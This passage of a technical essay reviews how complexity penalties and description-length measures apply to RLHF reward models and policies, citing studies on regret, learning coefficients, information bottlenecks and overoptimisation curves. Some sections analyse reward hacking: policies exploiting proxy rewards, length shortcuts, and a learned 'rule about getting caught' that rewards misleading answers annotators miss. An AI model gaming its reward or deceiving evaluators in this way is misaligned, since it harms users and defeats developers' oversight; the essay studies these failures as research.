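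| Code | MNIST, thousands of bits | CIFAR-10, thousands of bits |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 199 | 166 |
| Raw 32-bit weights | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
| Compressed network | over 400 | over 14,000 |
| Variational code | 22.2 | 89.0 |
| Prequential code | 4.1 | 45.3 |

The variational code treats each weight as uncertain and encodes it only as precisely as needed. Blier and Ollivier expected it to do well because variational training explicitly minimises this code length, but it gave much longer descriptions than the prequential code. The best networks under the variational code were also less accurate. Using a network with about 93% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 makes the labels 80 times longer to send under one code and almost three quarters shorter under another. A claim that a reward model is too complex for its data therefore has to specify which code was used.

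With the prequential code, random labels are no longer a problem. A network that has memorised one block of them predicts the next no better than chance, so the code doesn't compress the labels. No other code would do much better, because very few random strings have a description much shorter than themselves.

The prequential code is inefficient at first, because a large network that has seen few examples makes confident mistakes. After 1,000 examples, one of Blier and Ollivier's networks encoded new CIFAR-10 labels in fewer bits than they would take without a model, but its total code length did not become shorter until 5,000. Switching between models as the data accumulate reduces the problem. The code length depends on the training procedure as well as the architecture. Developers therefore have to choose a training procedure instead of a language for writing rules, and a different procedure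 could reverse a close comparison between two reward models.

If rules A and B agree on every pair, the data give no evidence for one over the other under either the two-part code or the prequential code. The prequential code can then separate them only by how quickly a network learns each one.

### Regret as a measure of what training stored

The prequential total covers the labels and the network together. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, try to isolate the network's share by subtracting the bits that the fully trained network would need to encode the same labels. They call the difference the regret. If the final reward model needs 0.6 bits per choice, or 36,000 bits in all, the regret is 42,000 − 36,000 = 6,000 bits.

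They prove that the average regret is at least the number of bits needed to specify the trained weights to someone who knows the inputs and the distribution of weights that training would produce from them. This holds if the final network gives the training labels at least as high a probability as they would have for someone who saw only the inputs and the weights. That condition can fail if the network fits the data poorly, or if it memorises the data so thoroughly that the weights almost identify the labels. Nobody can check the condition directly for a real network. It seems doubtful for human comparisons, since the reward model that Singhal and colleagues tracked still made uncertain predictions on most of its training pairs.

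Yang and colleagues trained 540 image networks on CIFAR-10 and 99 on CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes, while varying depth, weight decay and other settings. On CIFAR-10, the regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between training and test loss. The best alternative they compared combined information in the weights with information in the network's internal activity, and its correlation was 0.84. An estimate of the information in the weights alone reached 0.25. Three CIFAR-100 networks had negative regret, which makes no sense as a description length. All three were small, had very strong weight decay, and got fewer than a quarter of their training images right.

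The network predicts each block before training on it, so the regret resembles a running total of the gap between error on new data and error on training data. This is close to measuring generalisation directly, which makes the high correlation less surprising. The regret is still useful to a developer who has no separate test set.

Yang and colleagues also derive a bound on test error from the regret. For deterministic training, the bound has to encode which examples are in the training set and which are in the test set, and m training and n test examples can be split in C(m + n, m) ways. If a fixed set of predictions gets every test example wrong under at least one split, a random split gives that result with probability at least 1/C(m + n, m). The bound only excludes outcomes whose probability is below a still smaller threshold, so it allows a test error rate of 100% however small the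 regret. The evidence that regret is a guide to generalisation therefore comes from the correlation rather than from this bound.

### The volume of good weights

Flatness failed because it measured curvature at one point. Singular learning theory, developed by Sumio Watanabe, instead measures how quickly the volume of good weight settings shrinks as the tolerance for extra loss falls. If the volume within tolerance ε shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, then λ is the local learning coefficient. Specifying a setting within that tolerance takes about λ × log₂(1/ε) bits.

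Suppose there are two weights between −1 and 1 and the tolerance is 1/1,024. If the loss rises by the sum of the squared weights, only about 1 setting in 1,300 is good enough, λ is 1, and specifying one takes about 10 bits. If the second weight doesn't affect the loss, 1 setting in 32 is good enough, λ is ½, and it takes 5 bits. If the second weight still has no effect and the loss rises by the fourth power of the first, λ is ¼ and it takes 2.5 bits.

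The coefficient λ passes the rescaling test. In the tiny network, every setting with uv = 1 fits perfectly. λ is ½ at both u = 1, v = 1 and u = 10, v = 0.1, although the curvature is fifty times greater at the second point.

In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) connect this coefficient to MDL. They prove that, when the data are independent and the network can represent the true distribution exactly, some two-part code needs only about λ log n bits more than a code based on that distribution. For a classical model with d parameters, λ is d/2, so a model with seven billion parameters and 60,000 comparisons would need about 56 billion extra bits, which is hardly better than sending the weights themselves. In a neural network, λ can be far smaller because many changes to the weights don't change the function.

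The true coefficient of a large language model is unknown, so Urdshals and colleagues checked estimates of it against how far the models could be compressed. They used Pythia language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, with copies saved at many stages of training. They rounded each copy's weights more and more coarsely until its loss had risen by 0.5. Copies with a higher estimated coefficient generally tolerated less rounding, and over a large part of training a straight-line fit accounted for 98% of the variation.

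The correlation is encouraging because researchers make the two measurements in very different ways, but both change steadily during training, so some correlation was likely anyway. Urdshals and colleagues warn that the estimates depend on the settings of the estimation method and probably differ from the true values. They suggest that a good complexity measure could distinguish memorised from general solutions and so help predict behaviour outside the training distribution, but they did not test such predictions.

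### MDL against weight penalties on formal languages

Measuring complexity after training is easier than training a network to be simple. Formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules, provide a clean test because researchers can build a perfect network by hand and check whether it scores better than other networks on a training objective.

Lan and colleagues used strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. They built a small recurrent network that counts the letters and is correct at any length. They also trained networks of the same size in 3,360 ways, varying the penalty, the amount of data, early stopping and other settings. The trained network with the best validation loss had seen strings with at most 21 a's during training. It correctly handled strings with up to 72 a's and began to fail beyond that. Its accuracy on the predictable parts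 of strings with up to 1,500 a's was 77.3%.

The two networks predicted the training strings almost equally well, so the difference in their scores came mainly from the penalty. With L2, the squared-weight penalty used in weight decay, at its weakest setting, the trained network had a loss of 42 and the perfect one a loss of 37,200. The perfect network needs weights of 127 to keep its counter exact. L2 penalises such a weight by its square, 16,129, while the fraction code encodes 127 in 19 bits. Under MDL, the perfect network had the lower score, 3,920 compared with 5,880 for the trained one.

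Lan and colleagues then varied the weights of the perfect network in two random directions and looked for the lowest loss nearby under each objective. Only MDL had its minimum at the perfect network. The best point under L2 was 99.87% accurate. Under L1, which penalises the absolute size of the weights, accuracy ranged from 100% with a weak penalty to zero with a strong one. The search covered only a small slice of the possible weights, so there may be better networks elsewhere under any of the objectives.

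Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, extended the comparison to six languages. They used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps those with better scores. The population included a perfect network from the start, so the experiment tested whether each objective would keep it, not whether the search could discover it. This table gives the percentage by which the selected network's test loss exceeded the theoretical optimum:

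| Language | MDL | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of a's and b's | 0.1 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 13.0 |
| Equal numbers of a's, b's and c's | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| Matched brackets, one kind | 0.1 | 7.5 | 10.7 | 15.1 |
| Matched brackets, two kinds | 2.0 | 16.1 | 21.3 | 12.5 |
| Nested sums | −0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| Small fragment of English | 2.0 | 12.6 | 21.0 | 39.4 |

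Many of the selected networks gave zero probability to a correct symbol, which makes the loss infinite. Abudy and colleagues replaced the zeros with a tiny probability, so the exact size of those gaps depends on the value they chose. When they fixed the architecture and let the search change only the weights, L1 and L2 did about as well as MDL on the two counting languages. On the English fragment, however, the gap was 12.7% for L1 and 39.3% for L2, compared with 0.8% for MDL.

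MDL did not always keep the perfect network either. For the language with two kinds of brackets, the perfect network took 579 bits to state and the selected one 327. The selected network needed only 9 more bits to encode the training strings, so its total description was 243 bits shorter, although it did 2% worse on the test. The perfect network was built by hand and may have been longer than necessary, but MDL still selected an approximation over a correct solution. More training strings would have increased the penalty for the approximation, just as more comparisons shifted the choice from rule A to rule B.

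Gradient descent cannot minimise the fraction code because a tiny change to a weight can make its fraction much longer or shorter, which leaves the objective without a useful slope. The genetic search ran on 250 processor cores for up to 48 hours, even though its networks were far smaller than a reward model. When Abudy and colleagues started gradient descent from perfect or nearly perfect weights, it moved away from them whether it used L1, L2 or no penalty. The damage was often slight. For matched brackets of one kind, the gap grew from 0.8% to 1.0% without a penalty, 4.4% with L2 and 5.0% with L1. They tried only one penalty strength, and a weaker one might have done less harm.

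One way round the difficulty is to penalise the description length of something other than the weights. In *Learning Options via Compression*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained agents to divide recorded behaviour into reusable skills. Learning a separate skill for each recording, or for each single action, would reproduce the data perfectly but be useless for a new task. They penalised the number of bits needed to specify the sequence of skills, which gradient descent can reduce. They left out the description length of the network itself, calling a proper measure of it "a tall order".

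### Simplicity bias and shortcuts

Gradient training may favour simple functions even without a complexity penalty. Abudy and colleagues cite two papers for the claim that gradient descent is biased towards solutions that generalise, one of which is *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), by Chris Mingard and colleagues. The volume measure shows how such a bias could arise. Suppose two functions both fit the data, and one takes up a thousandth of all possible weight settings while the other takes up a billionth. Someone who picked settings at random until one fitted the data would find the first function a million times more often than the second. In the code that Urdshals and colleagues use, a function's length is the negative logarithm of its share of the volume, so these functions take about 10 and 30 bits.

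Gradient descent doesn't pick settings at random, so its results may not match those volumes. Abudy and colleagues suggest that gradient descent's successes may simply come from imperfect optimisation, because a network that fully minimised its training loss would overfit. In that case, the benefit might shrink as optimisers improve.

A bias towards large volumes of weight space would help to rule out functions of the form r + g, which match a reward r on every judged answer and differ from it elsewhere. Most choices of g are irregular, with separate bonuses for particular unseen answers. A network would need very specific weights to represent them, so the bias makes them unlikely.

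But a simplicity bias would also make shortcuts such as "prefer the longer answer" more likely, because a network can represent them with very little machinery. This rule also captures a real regularity in the data. In the data set where the longer answer won 55.7% of the time, length alone would shorten the encoding of 60,000 choices by about 560 bits, so MDL would include the rule in any code that can state it in fewer bits than that. The reward model that Singhal and colleagues trained on that data set relied on length far more than this regularity would justify. That fits a bias towards simple features, though they attributed it to a small set of easy examples.

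### Complexity relative to a pretrained model

Developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model. The sender and receiver can both have that model in advance, so only the changes from fine-tuning need describing. Urdshals and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues on RoBERTa, a language model with 335 million parameters. Adjusting just 200 numbers was enough to reach 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning on one task. Those numbers set how far to move the weights along fixed directions, which the receiver can reconstruct.

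At 32 bits each, 200 numbers take 6,400 bits. If a reward model could be described in 6,400 bits, the Occam bound would become useful. With 60,000 comparisons and 95% confidence, it would add 0.19 to the training error. For a model with seven billion 16-bit weights, it adds about 800, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. However, a task that needs 200 numbers in one model may need many more in another.

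A rule takes few bits to describe in this sense if the base model already represents its terms. Suppose a pretrained model has 65,536 features that a new final layer can read, including "long", "correct" and "complete". Naming one feature takes 16 bits, so rule A takes 16 bits and rule B, which needs two features, takes 32. With the error rates from the earlier example, MDL would then switch from A to B after a little over 50 comparisons instead of 95. If the base model had no feature for correctness, fine-tuning would have to build one. Over 60,000 comparisons, rule B saves about 20,000 bits of corrections, so MDL would still choose it if building the feature took fewer bits than that.

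In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) propose a measure of how much predictive structure fine-tuning writes into a model's parameters. Like the regret, it starts from the prequential code length and subtracts the bits that the final model would need, but according to Yang and colleagues, it evaluates the final model on test data instead of the training labels. A network that memorised 60,000 random choices would therefore have a regret of about 60,000 bits or more, because it needs almost no bits for the labels it has memorised. Its excess description length would be near zero, because it has learned nothing that helps with new choices.

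Developers should therefore use the regret to measure how much a reward model has absorbed from annotators' mistakes, and the excess description length to measure how much it has learned about their general preferences. Neither number shows which preference the model has learned. Donoway and colleagues also show in toy models that structure on rare inputs contributes proportionally little to their measure. If long, wrong answers appear in 1% of 60,000 comparisons, and learning to reject them saves half a bit each time, this accounts for 300 of the 18,000 bits saved in the earlier example. Policy training could make such answers common, but the measure weights them only by their frequency in the comparison data.

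The base model can also shorten the descriptions of look-alike rules, so which rule is simpler depends on the model. If it has features for "sounds correct" and "annotators will believe this", each takes the same 16 bits to name as "correct". A smaller model might represent confident wording but not truth, and the wrong rule would then take far fewer bits to describe than the right one.

A developer could test this for a particular base model by labelling the same pairs of answers twice, once by the intended rule and once by a suspected rival, then fine-tuning a fresh copy of the model on each set of labels. The set with the shorter prequential code follows the rule that this model learns more readily. The test needs labels known to follow the intended rule, and it can only compare rivals that someone has already thought of.

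## Methods that keep reward models and policies simple

Developers who train reward models rarely compute a description length. They usually add a penalty to the training objective that limits something gradient descent can reduce, such as the size of the scores or how much information from an answer the model uses to score it. These quantities can be small for a rule with a long description, or the reverse, so each method needs its own evidence that it helps on cases nobody judged.

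### Limits on the size of the scores

Suppose a reward model already ranks every training pair as the annotators did. Doubling all its scores leaves the rankings unchanged but lowers the Bradley-Terry loss on every pair. The loss is 0.31 when the preferred answer scores 1 point higher than the other, 0.007 when it scores 5 points higher, and 0.00005 when it scores 10 points higher. No finite scores minimise this loss, so training keeps widening the score gaps for as long as it runs.

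Short training limits the scores even without a penalty. If gradient descent directly adjusts a single gap between two scores, starting from zero, then gap + e^gap is approximately t + 1, where t is the number of training steps multiplied by the step size. The gap reaches 4.6 when t is 100 and 9.2 when t is 10,000, so a hundred times as much training only doubles it. The scale of the scores matters once policy training begins, because multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing the strength of the KL penalty by ten.

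Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, study feedback in which annotators also say how much better one answer is, on a scale from −3 (significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better). Their reward model learns six thresholds that divide the possible gaps into seven ranges, one for each level. Writing t₂ and t₃ for the top two thresholds, the probability of level 2 is

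P(level 2) = sigmoid(t₃ − gap) − sigmoid(t₂ − gap)

If t₂ is 1.5, t₃ is 3 and the gap is 2, this probability is 0.35. Multiplying all three by ten raises it to 0.99. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if some solution puts every training gap in the right range, scaling that solution up brings the loss ever closer to zero. They therefore add a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared thresholds.

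They also state that the penalty guarantees a finite optimum, which seems too strong. The top level has no upper threshold, so a wider gap always lowers the loss on a pair labelled "significantly better", whatever the thresholds are. In their measurements, however, with λ at 0.1 or 1, the scores on validation data settled between about 0 and 2 for preferred answers and between about −1 and −2 for rejected ones. Without the penalty, the two sets of scores kept moving apart.

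Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on two data sets and compared their method with three existing ways of using graded feedback. The method's most successful version, which makes the thresholds symmetric around zero, beat the best of the three on RM-Bench in four of the six cases, by at most 1.7 percentage points. On RewardBench, another benchmark for reward models, it did so in three of six. On RM-Bench's Hard pairs, where the wrong answer has the richer style, its accuracy ranged from 29.4% to 48.7%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Limiting the scale of the scores could hardly change that, since shrinking them all doesn't make a model that prefers long wrong answers prefer short correct ones.

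The method looks better in a comparison with a plain Bradley-Terry model. Errors on RewardBench fell from 433 to 282, and the average gap in favour of the wrong answer fell from 3.83 to 0.50. Only the drop in errors is clear evidence of improvement, because dividing all the plain model's scores by eight would shrink its average gap about as much without correcting any errors. The plain model's training also didn't use the strength of annotators' preferences, so this extra information may explain the improvement better than the penalty does.

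Bounded scores did not prevent overfitting either. On one data set, the penalised model predicted the exact level for 60.2% of training comparisons but 29.7% of test comparisons.

### A prior on preference probabilities

A second way to bound the scores is to penalise confident predictions. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, built a reward model that reads N example comparisons before it scores a new pair, so that it can follow different preferences without retraining. For each answer it outputs a utility and a confidence. The utilities give an expected probability, m = sigmoid(u(a) − u(b)), exactly as in the Bradley-Terry model. The confidences determine how tightly the model's belief is concentrated around m. Together they define a Beta distribution, which is a standard distribution over numbers between 0 and 1, for the probability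 z that a is the preferred answer. When a is the answer the annotator chose, training minimises

expected value of −ln z + w × KL(Beta distribution, uniform distribution)

where w = λ/N, so the pull towards the uniform distribution weakens as the model sees more examples.

Hong and colleagues prove that, for a single comparison, this loss has exactly one minimum, at m = (1 + 1/w) / (2 + 1/w). The corresponding utility gap is ln(1 + 1/w), which is finite.

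| λ | Examples (N) | w | Best m | Best gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.7 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.92 | 2.4 |
| 0.1 | 16 | 0.00625 | 0.994 | 5.1 |

The first row is ordinary Bayesian inference, in which one observed choice moves a uniform prior to a posterior of two thirds. Lowering w is equivalent to counting that choice repeatedly, ten times in the second row and 160 times in the third. Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy for models that are wrong about the data did the opposite, counting each observation as less than one.

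Hong and colleagues say the theorem guarantees the prevention of over-optimisation, by which they mean predicted probabilities rising to 1. It does not cover the other sense of overoptimisation, in which a policy loses intended reward while its proxy reward rises. The theorem treats one training comparison at a time and lets the mean and concentration take any value, whereas a real network must fit all the comparisons with the same weights. It also sets no limit on the gap between two answers that nobody judged. If length and correctness never conflict in the data, a model that follows rule A can reach the optimum on every pair.

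The best evidence for the penalty comes from an experiment in which Hong and colleagues removed it. They reversed some of the examples and measured how often the model followed the reversed preference on new pairs. If 30% of the examples are reversed, a well-calibrated model should follow the reversed preference 30% of the time. On a safety data set, with 32 examples, the average discrepancy was 25 percentage points without the penalty, 14 with a fixed w of 0.1, and 10 when w fell as N grew.

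The penalised model was not clearly more accurate than an ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained on the same preference data. It scored 60.5% on RM-Bench with one example and 70.8% with 64, while the ordinary model scored 70.2% with none. The examples came from the same benchmark domain as the test questions, so the penalised model needed examples from the new domain to match the ordinary one.

Hong and colleagues also used their reward model to train a small language model in mathematics. With λ at 0.1, the resulting policy solved 53.8% of the 500 problems in the MATH500 test, 12 more problems than a policy trained on the ordinary reward model, which solved 51.4%. With the stronger penalty, λ at 0.5, the policy solved 50.2%, which was worse than using the ordinary reward model. The reward in this experiment was the utility multiplied by a function of the confidence, a heuristic that the theorem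 does not cover.

### Limits on what a score can use

A reward model can have small, cautious scores and still base them on the wrong features. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, tried to limit the features instead, using an information bottleneck. The reward model first reduces each answer X to a short list of numbers S, then computes the score from S alone. The aim is for S to say as much as possible about the human choice Y and as little as possible about anything else in the answer:

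maximise I(S; Y) − β × I(X; S given Y)

Here I(S; Y) is the mutual information, the average number of bits that knowing S provides about Y, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Neither quantity is practical to compute for long texts, so Miao and colleagues train on an approximation. For each comparison, it maximises

ln sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) − β × (KL for the chosen answer + KL for the rejected answer)

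The language model outputs a mean and a spread for each number in S, and training draws the number at random from the distribution they define. Each KL term measures how far one of these distributions is from a standard one with mean 0 and spread 1. A number that keeps the standard distribution for every answer carries no information and adds no penalty. A number with mean 2 and spread 0.5 adds a penalty of 3.3 bits. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) keeps the same objective.

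This penalty counts the bits of information that the score uses from each answer, rather than the bits needed to state the rule. Whether an answer is correct is one bit, however much knowledge it takes to work out. An answer's length, sorted into 16 equal-sized groups, is four bits. A bottleneck might therefore favour rule B when description length favours rule A. But whether an answer is "corrong" and whether annotators will believe it are also one bit each, so the bottleneck can't separate these rules from the intended one.

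A bottleneck can remove weak shortcuts. In the data set where the longer answer won 55.7% of the time, knowing which answer was longer gives only about 0.009 bits of information about each choice, so a moderate penalty would outweigh it. If a shortcut predicts the judgements as well as correctness does and takes no more bits to represent, any penalty weak enough to keep correctness will also keep the shortcut.

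To test whether the method reduces overoptimisation, Miao and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the known intended reward. They used it to label pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on those labels. They then trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy using each smaller model as the reward. In one version, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators.

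With a standard 1.4-billion-parameter reward model, the gold score eventually fell while the proxy score kept rising, and the noisy labels made this much worse. With the bottleneck, both scores kept rising in both versions. This is good evidence that the penalty can help when the policy produces answers unlike those in the comparisons. But the gold judge was also a fine-tuned language model, so a similar network could represent the intended reward. Such a network may not be able to represent what people want.

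The bottleneck can also help detect when policy training has gone too far. When this happened, many of the policy's answers became outliers in S, a pattern Miao and colleagues did not see in reward models without a bottleneck. They turned the pattern into a warning index, which a developer could use to decide when to stop policy training if no gold judge is available.

Rui Yang and colleagues proposed a different limit on representations in 2024. Fine-tuning a language model to output scores can damage its hidden states, the internal activity it used to predict text. Their method keeps the part of the network that generates text and trains it alongside the part that outputs scores, using the same hidden states and a weighted sum of a reward loss and a text-generation loss. The text-generation loss makes it harder for the model to lose what it learned in pretraining, and so favours rules close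 to what the base model already represents.

In a later test by Hong and colleagues, a released model trained with this method scored 68.2% on RM-Bench, against 70.2% for the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. It did better on code (57.8% against 53.2%) and worse on chat (62.7% against 69.3%) and safety (90.0% against 96.0%). These were finished models from different developers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, but it shows that a model with regularised hidden states can still do worse than an ordinary one on new data.

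### Compression into words

A reward model's features are hard to inspect, whatever penalty was used in training, but people can read a written list of principles. In Constitutional AI, a language model judges answers by such a list. Inverse Constitutional AI starts from human comparisons and searches for a short list of principles that would lead a language model to make the same choices. The share of those choices that the model reproduces using the list is called the reconstruction accuracy.

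This resembles the two-part code, with the principles as the rule and the wrongly reconstructed choices as the errors. Suppose a list has five principles of 20 words each, each word takes 10 bits, and the principles reconstruct 70% of the choices correctly. The principles take 1,000 bits, and the corrections take about 0.88 bits per choice. For 60,000 comparisons the total is about 53,900 bits, which is 6,100 fewer than sending the choices without a rule, at one bit each. Below about 8,400 comparisons, the list takes more bits than it saves. With 60,000 comparisons, a sixth principle of the same length has to correct about 160 predictions to be worth adding.

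The invented list's 70% reconstruction accuracy may partly reflect the language model's own preferences, since the model would probably agree with people more often than chance even without any principles. To measure what the list adds, a developer should subtract the accuracy the same model achieves without it. Different lists can also fit equally well, as rules A and B do on pairs where they agree. To find out which list generalises, the developer would have to test both on comparisons from another source, where length and correctness conflict.

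The description length of a written principle depends on the model that applies it, because a short text is a short rule only for a model that can interpret it. Two language models that disagree about a medical question will apply the same principle in opposite ways, so the rule used to judge new cases consists of both the text and the model.

Hong and colleagues' experiments show how much depends on the model that reads the text, although theirs reads example comparisons instead of principles. When the examples favoured harmful or dishonest answers, the model followed the reversed preference on new pairs with up to 89% accuracy. The same weights therefore implemented nearly opposite rules depending on a short text in the input. But when they gave 64 examples to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, its accuracy on RM-Bench fell from 70.2% to 67.8%, because it had not been trained to treat examples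 as instructions.

Written principles have the practical advantage that people can object to them. A developer who finds "prefer the longer answer" on the list can delete it, which is difficult to do with a direction in a network's hidden states. But that correction comes from the developer's judgement about the principle, and would be just as useful if the principle were 200 words long.

### A simple default policy

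The methods so far limit the reward model. Moskovitz, Kao and colleagues (2022), in *Minimum Description Length Control*, apply a complexity penalty to a policy that has to cope with new tasks. Their agent has two policies. The control policy chooses the actions and adapts to the current task. The default policy is shared across tasks and stores habits that have been useful in most of them. On each task, the control policy maximises

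reward on the task − α × KL between the default and control policies

so it can depart from its habits if the reward justifies it. After each task, the default policy is updated to minimise

bits for the default policy's weights + extra bits for encoding the control policies' actions

with a weight on the first term. That term uses the variational code from Blier and Ollivier's comparison, which gradient descent can minimise directly. A prior that favours zeros encourages the default policy to drop any input it doesn't need.

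In their first test, an agent moved around a grid of four connected rooms. The goal was somewhere in two of the rooms for 20,000 episodes, then somewhere in the other two. The simplified default policy learned to ignore the goal's location and rely on the agent's position and last move, which usually meant continuing towards the nearest door. This was still useful after the goal changed rooms. The agent adapted faster than one with an unpenalised default policy, which had overfitted to the first two rooms. It adapted about as fast as one whose default policy had the goal removed from its input by hand.

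A second test reversed the meaning of a cue. The goal was always in one of two corners, and an input marked the correct corner during the first 8,000 episodes and the wrong corner afterwards. The simplified default policy had again learned to ignore this input, and the agent recovered faster from the change. The penalty removed the cue because the goal's location was less useful than the agent's position for predicting the next step. In the running example, by contrast, the simple rule relied on a misleading cue, length. So a penalty on complexity can protect a policy from a bad cue if the cue is relatively uninformative during training, but not if it is the easiest way to predict what to do.

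Moskovitz and colleagues also trained simulated bodies on a few related tasks in turn. In one set, the agent had to balance a pole on a cart or swing it up from below. After learning to balance the pole, an agent with an unpenalised default policy never learned to swing it up, because it kept repeating what it had done in the previous task. With the penalty, the agent performed better on the hardest task when it had seen more tasks beforehand. When a simulated walker practised several tasks in parallel, the default policy ignored several velocity measurements and the label of the current task. Removing the same inputs by hand closed only part of the performance gap, so the penalty must also have changed something deeper in the network.

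Moskovitz and colleagues prove that the default policy's average regret after K tasks, which measures how much worse it predicts the best actions than the best fixed default distribution would, is at most

(D + 1) × ln(1/ε) / √K

where D is the complexity of the best default distribution, measured as its KL divergence from the prior in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), and ε is the lowest probability the default policy ever gives to a correct action. But the regret can never exceed ln(1/ε) anyway, so the bound says nothing new until K is larger than (D + 1)². If D is 9, that takes more than 100 tasks, and if D is 1,000, it takes about a million. The experiments with simulated bodies used three or four tasks, so their results don't depend on the theorem. The proof also assumes that tasks come independently from a fixed distribution, which Moskovitz and colleagues call unrealistic.

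All of these agents received the correct reward. In CoinRun, a default policy of this kind would probably learn to go right, and a control policy rewarded for the coin could still learn to turn back when the coin moved. If a reward model instead rewarded reaching the end of the level, the control policy would get no reward for turning back, however simple its behaviour was.

### What sets the strength of the penalty?

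Every method above has at least one number that sets the weight of complexity relative to fit. A strict two-part code has no such number, because a bit in the rule counts the same as a bit in the corrections. Ordinary Bayesian inference would likewise set w to 1 in Hong and colleagues' loss. Hong and colleagues tried λ at 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and kept 0.1 because it gave the lowest calibration error on test preferences. Training used up to 16 examples, so the penalty was 10 to 160 times weaker than the Bayesian value.

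Afsharrad and colleagues tried six values of λ between 0 and 10, and the best value ranged from 0.1 to 5 depending on the model and data set. They chose which saved copy of each model to keep by its accuracy on validation comparisons. They also tried weight decay on the network itself and found no improvement. Miao and colleagues suggest using their warning index to adjust settings when no gold judge is available. This avoids tuning on human judgements but depends on outliers being a reliable sign of overoptimisation. Moskovitz and colleagues' theorem fixes the weight on the default policy's complexity in advance and makes it shrink with the square root of the number of tasks. That is closer to a principled rule, but α still has to be chosen.

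A developer who tunes a complexity penalty on held-out judgements uses the penalty only to produce candidate models, then uses the judgements to choose among them. If the developer trains six models with different penalties and compares them on 1,000 fresh judgements, then with 95% confidence the chosen model's true error is at most 4.9 percentage points above its error on those judgements. This guarantee holds regardless of the models' complexity or size but, like the Occam bound, applies only to new cases drawn from the same distribution as the held-out ones.

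Tuning the strength of a complexity penalty can also undo the protection it was supposed to give. In the earlier example, where annotators missed one in ten misleading answers, the honest rule had a shorter two-part code than the rule about getting caught until there were about 6,200 judgements. Suppose the developer trains on 5,000 judgements and tests several penalties on another 1,000. The honest rule will mispredict about ten of the held-out judgements, and the rule about getting caught will mispredict none. If any of the penalties is weak enough to produce the second rule, the developer will choose that penalty.

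The developer could avoid this by asking more careful people to judge the held-out answers, with enough time to check each claim. They would catch some of the misleading answers that the original annotators missed, so the honest rule would do better in the comparison. The developer would stop adjusting the penalty where their judgements indicated, so any mistakes they shared with the original annotators would still favour the wrong rule.

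## When to stop training a policy against a learned reward

A complexity penalty can reduce a reward model's errors but won't remove them all, so developers still have to decide how far to train a policy on the reward model's scores. Overoptimisation begins when the policy loses more intended reward from answers the reward model overrates than it gains from answers that really are better. Researchers have tried to predict this point.

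### Overoptimisation curves

To find the turning point, a developer would have to measure the intended reward throughout training, which would take far too many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. Miao and colleagues later used the same design to test their bottleneck. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, Gao and colleagues labelled the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels, then optimised GPT-3 policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

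They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged, draws n answers from it and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. In both cases they measured the KL divergence from the initial policy in nats. For best-of-n this is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing the best of 1,000 answers amounts to 5.9 nats. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these curves fit the gold reward well:

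best-of-n: gold reward = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α describes the initial improvement and β the strength of the later decline. Gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then confirmed it in a new experiment with n up to 60,000, a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

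A developer who knew α and β could calculate when to stop, but under reinforcement learning the answer is very sensitive to small errors in either. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.4. The gold reward then peaks at 1.8, at 20 nats. A developer who estimated β as 0.3 would expect the peak at 106 nats and train until then, but the gold reward would have fallen to 0.7.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, and under reinforcement learning α was about the same for all sizes, so the gold score peaked later and higher for policies trained against larger reward models. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than guessing. Beyond that, more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, though α and β followed no clean trend. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training on the same comparisons four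 times made no difference. Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy gained less from optimisation, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL for both.

Random noise in the reward model would not produce a peak in gold reward. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and noise are normally distributed with the same variance, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of gold reward on average, however far optimisation goes. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, such as answers so long that extra length no longer indicates quality.

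Gao and colleagues' curves omit one source of overoptimisation. Their gold model's labels are correct by definition, while human labels can differ systematically from what people want. The paper cites Armstrong and Mindermann on this problem and calls the omission its main limitation. A policy trained on human feedback could therefore pass its peak earlier than a gold-model experiment would predict.

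### How much optimisation does more feedback justify?

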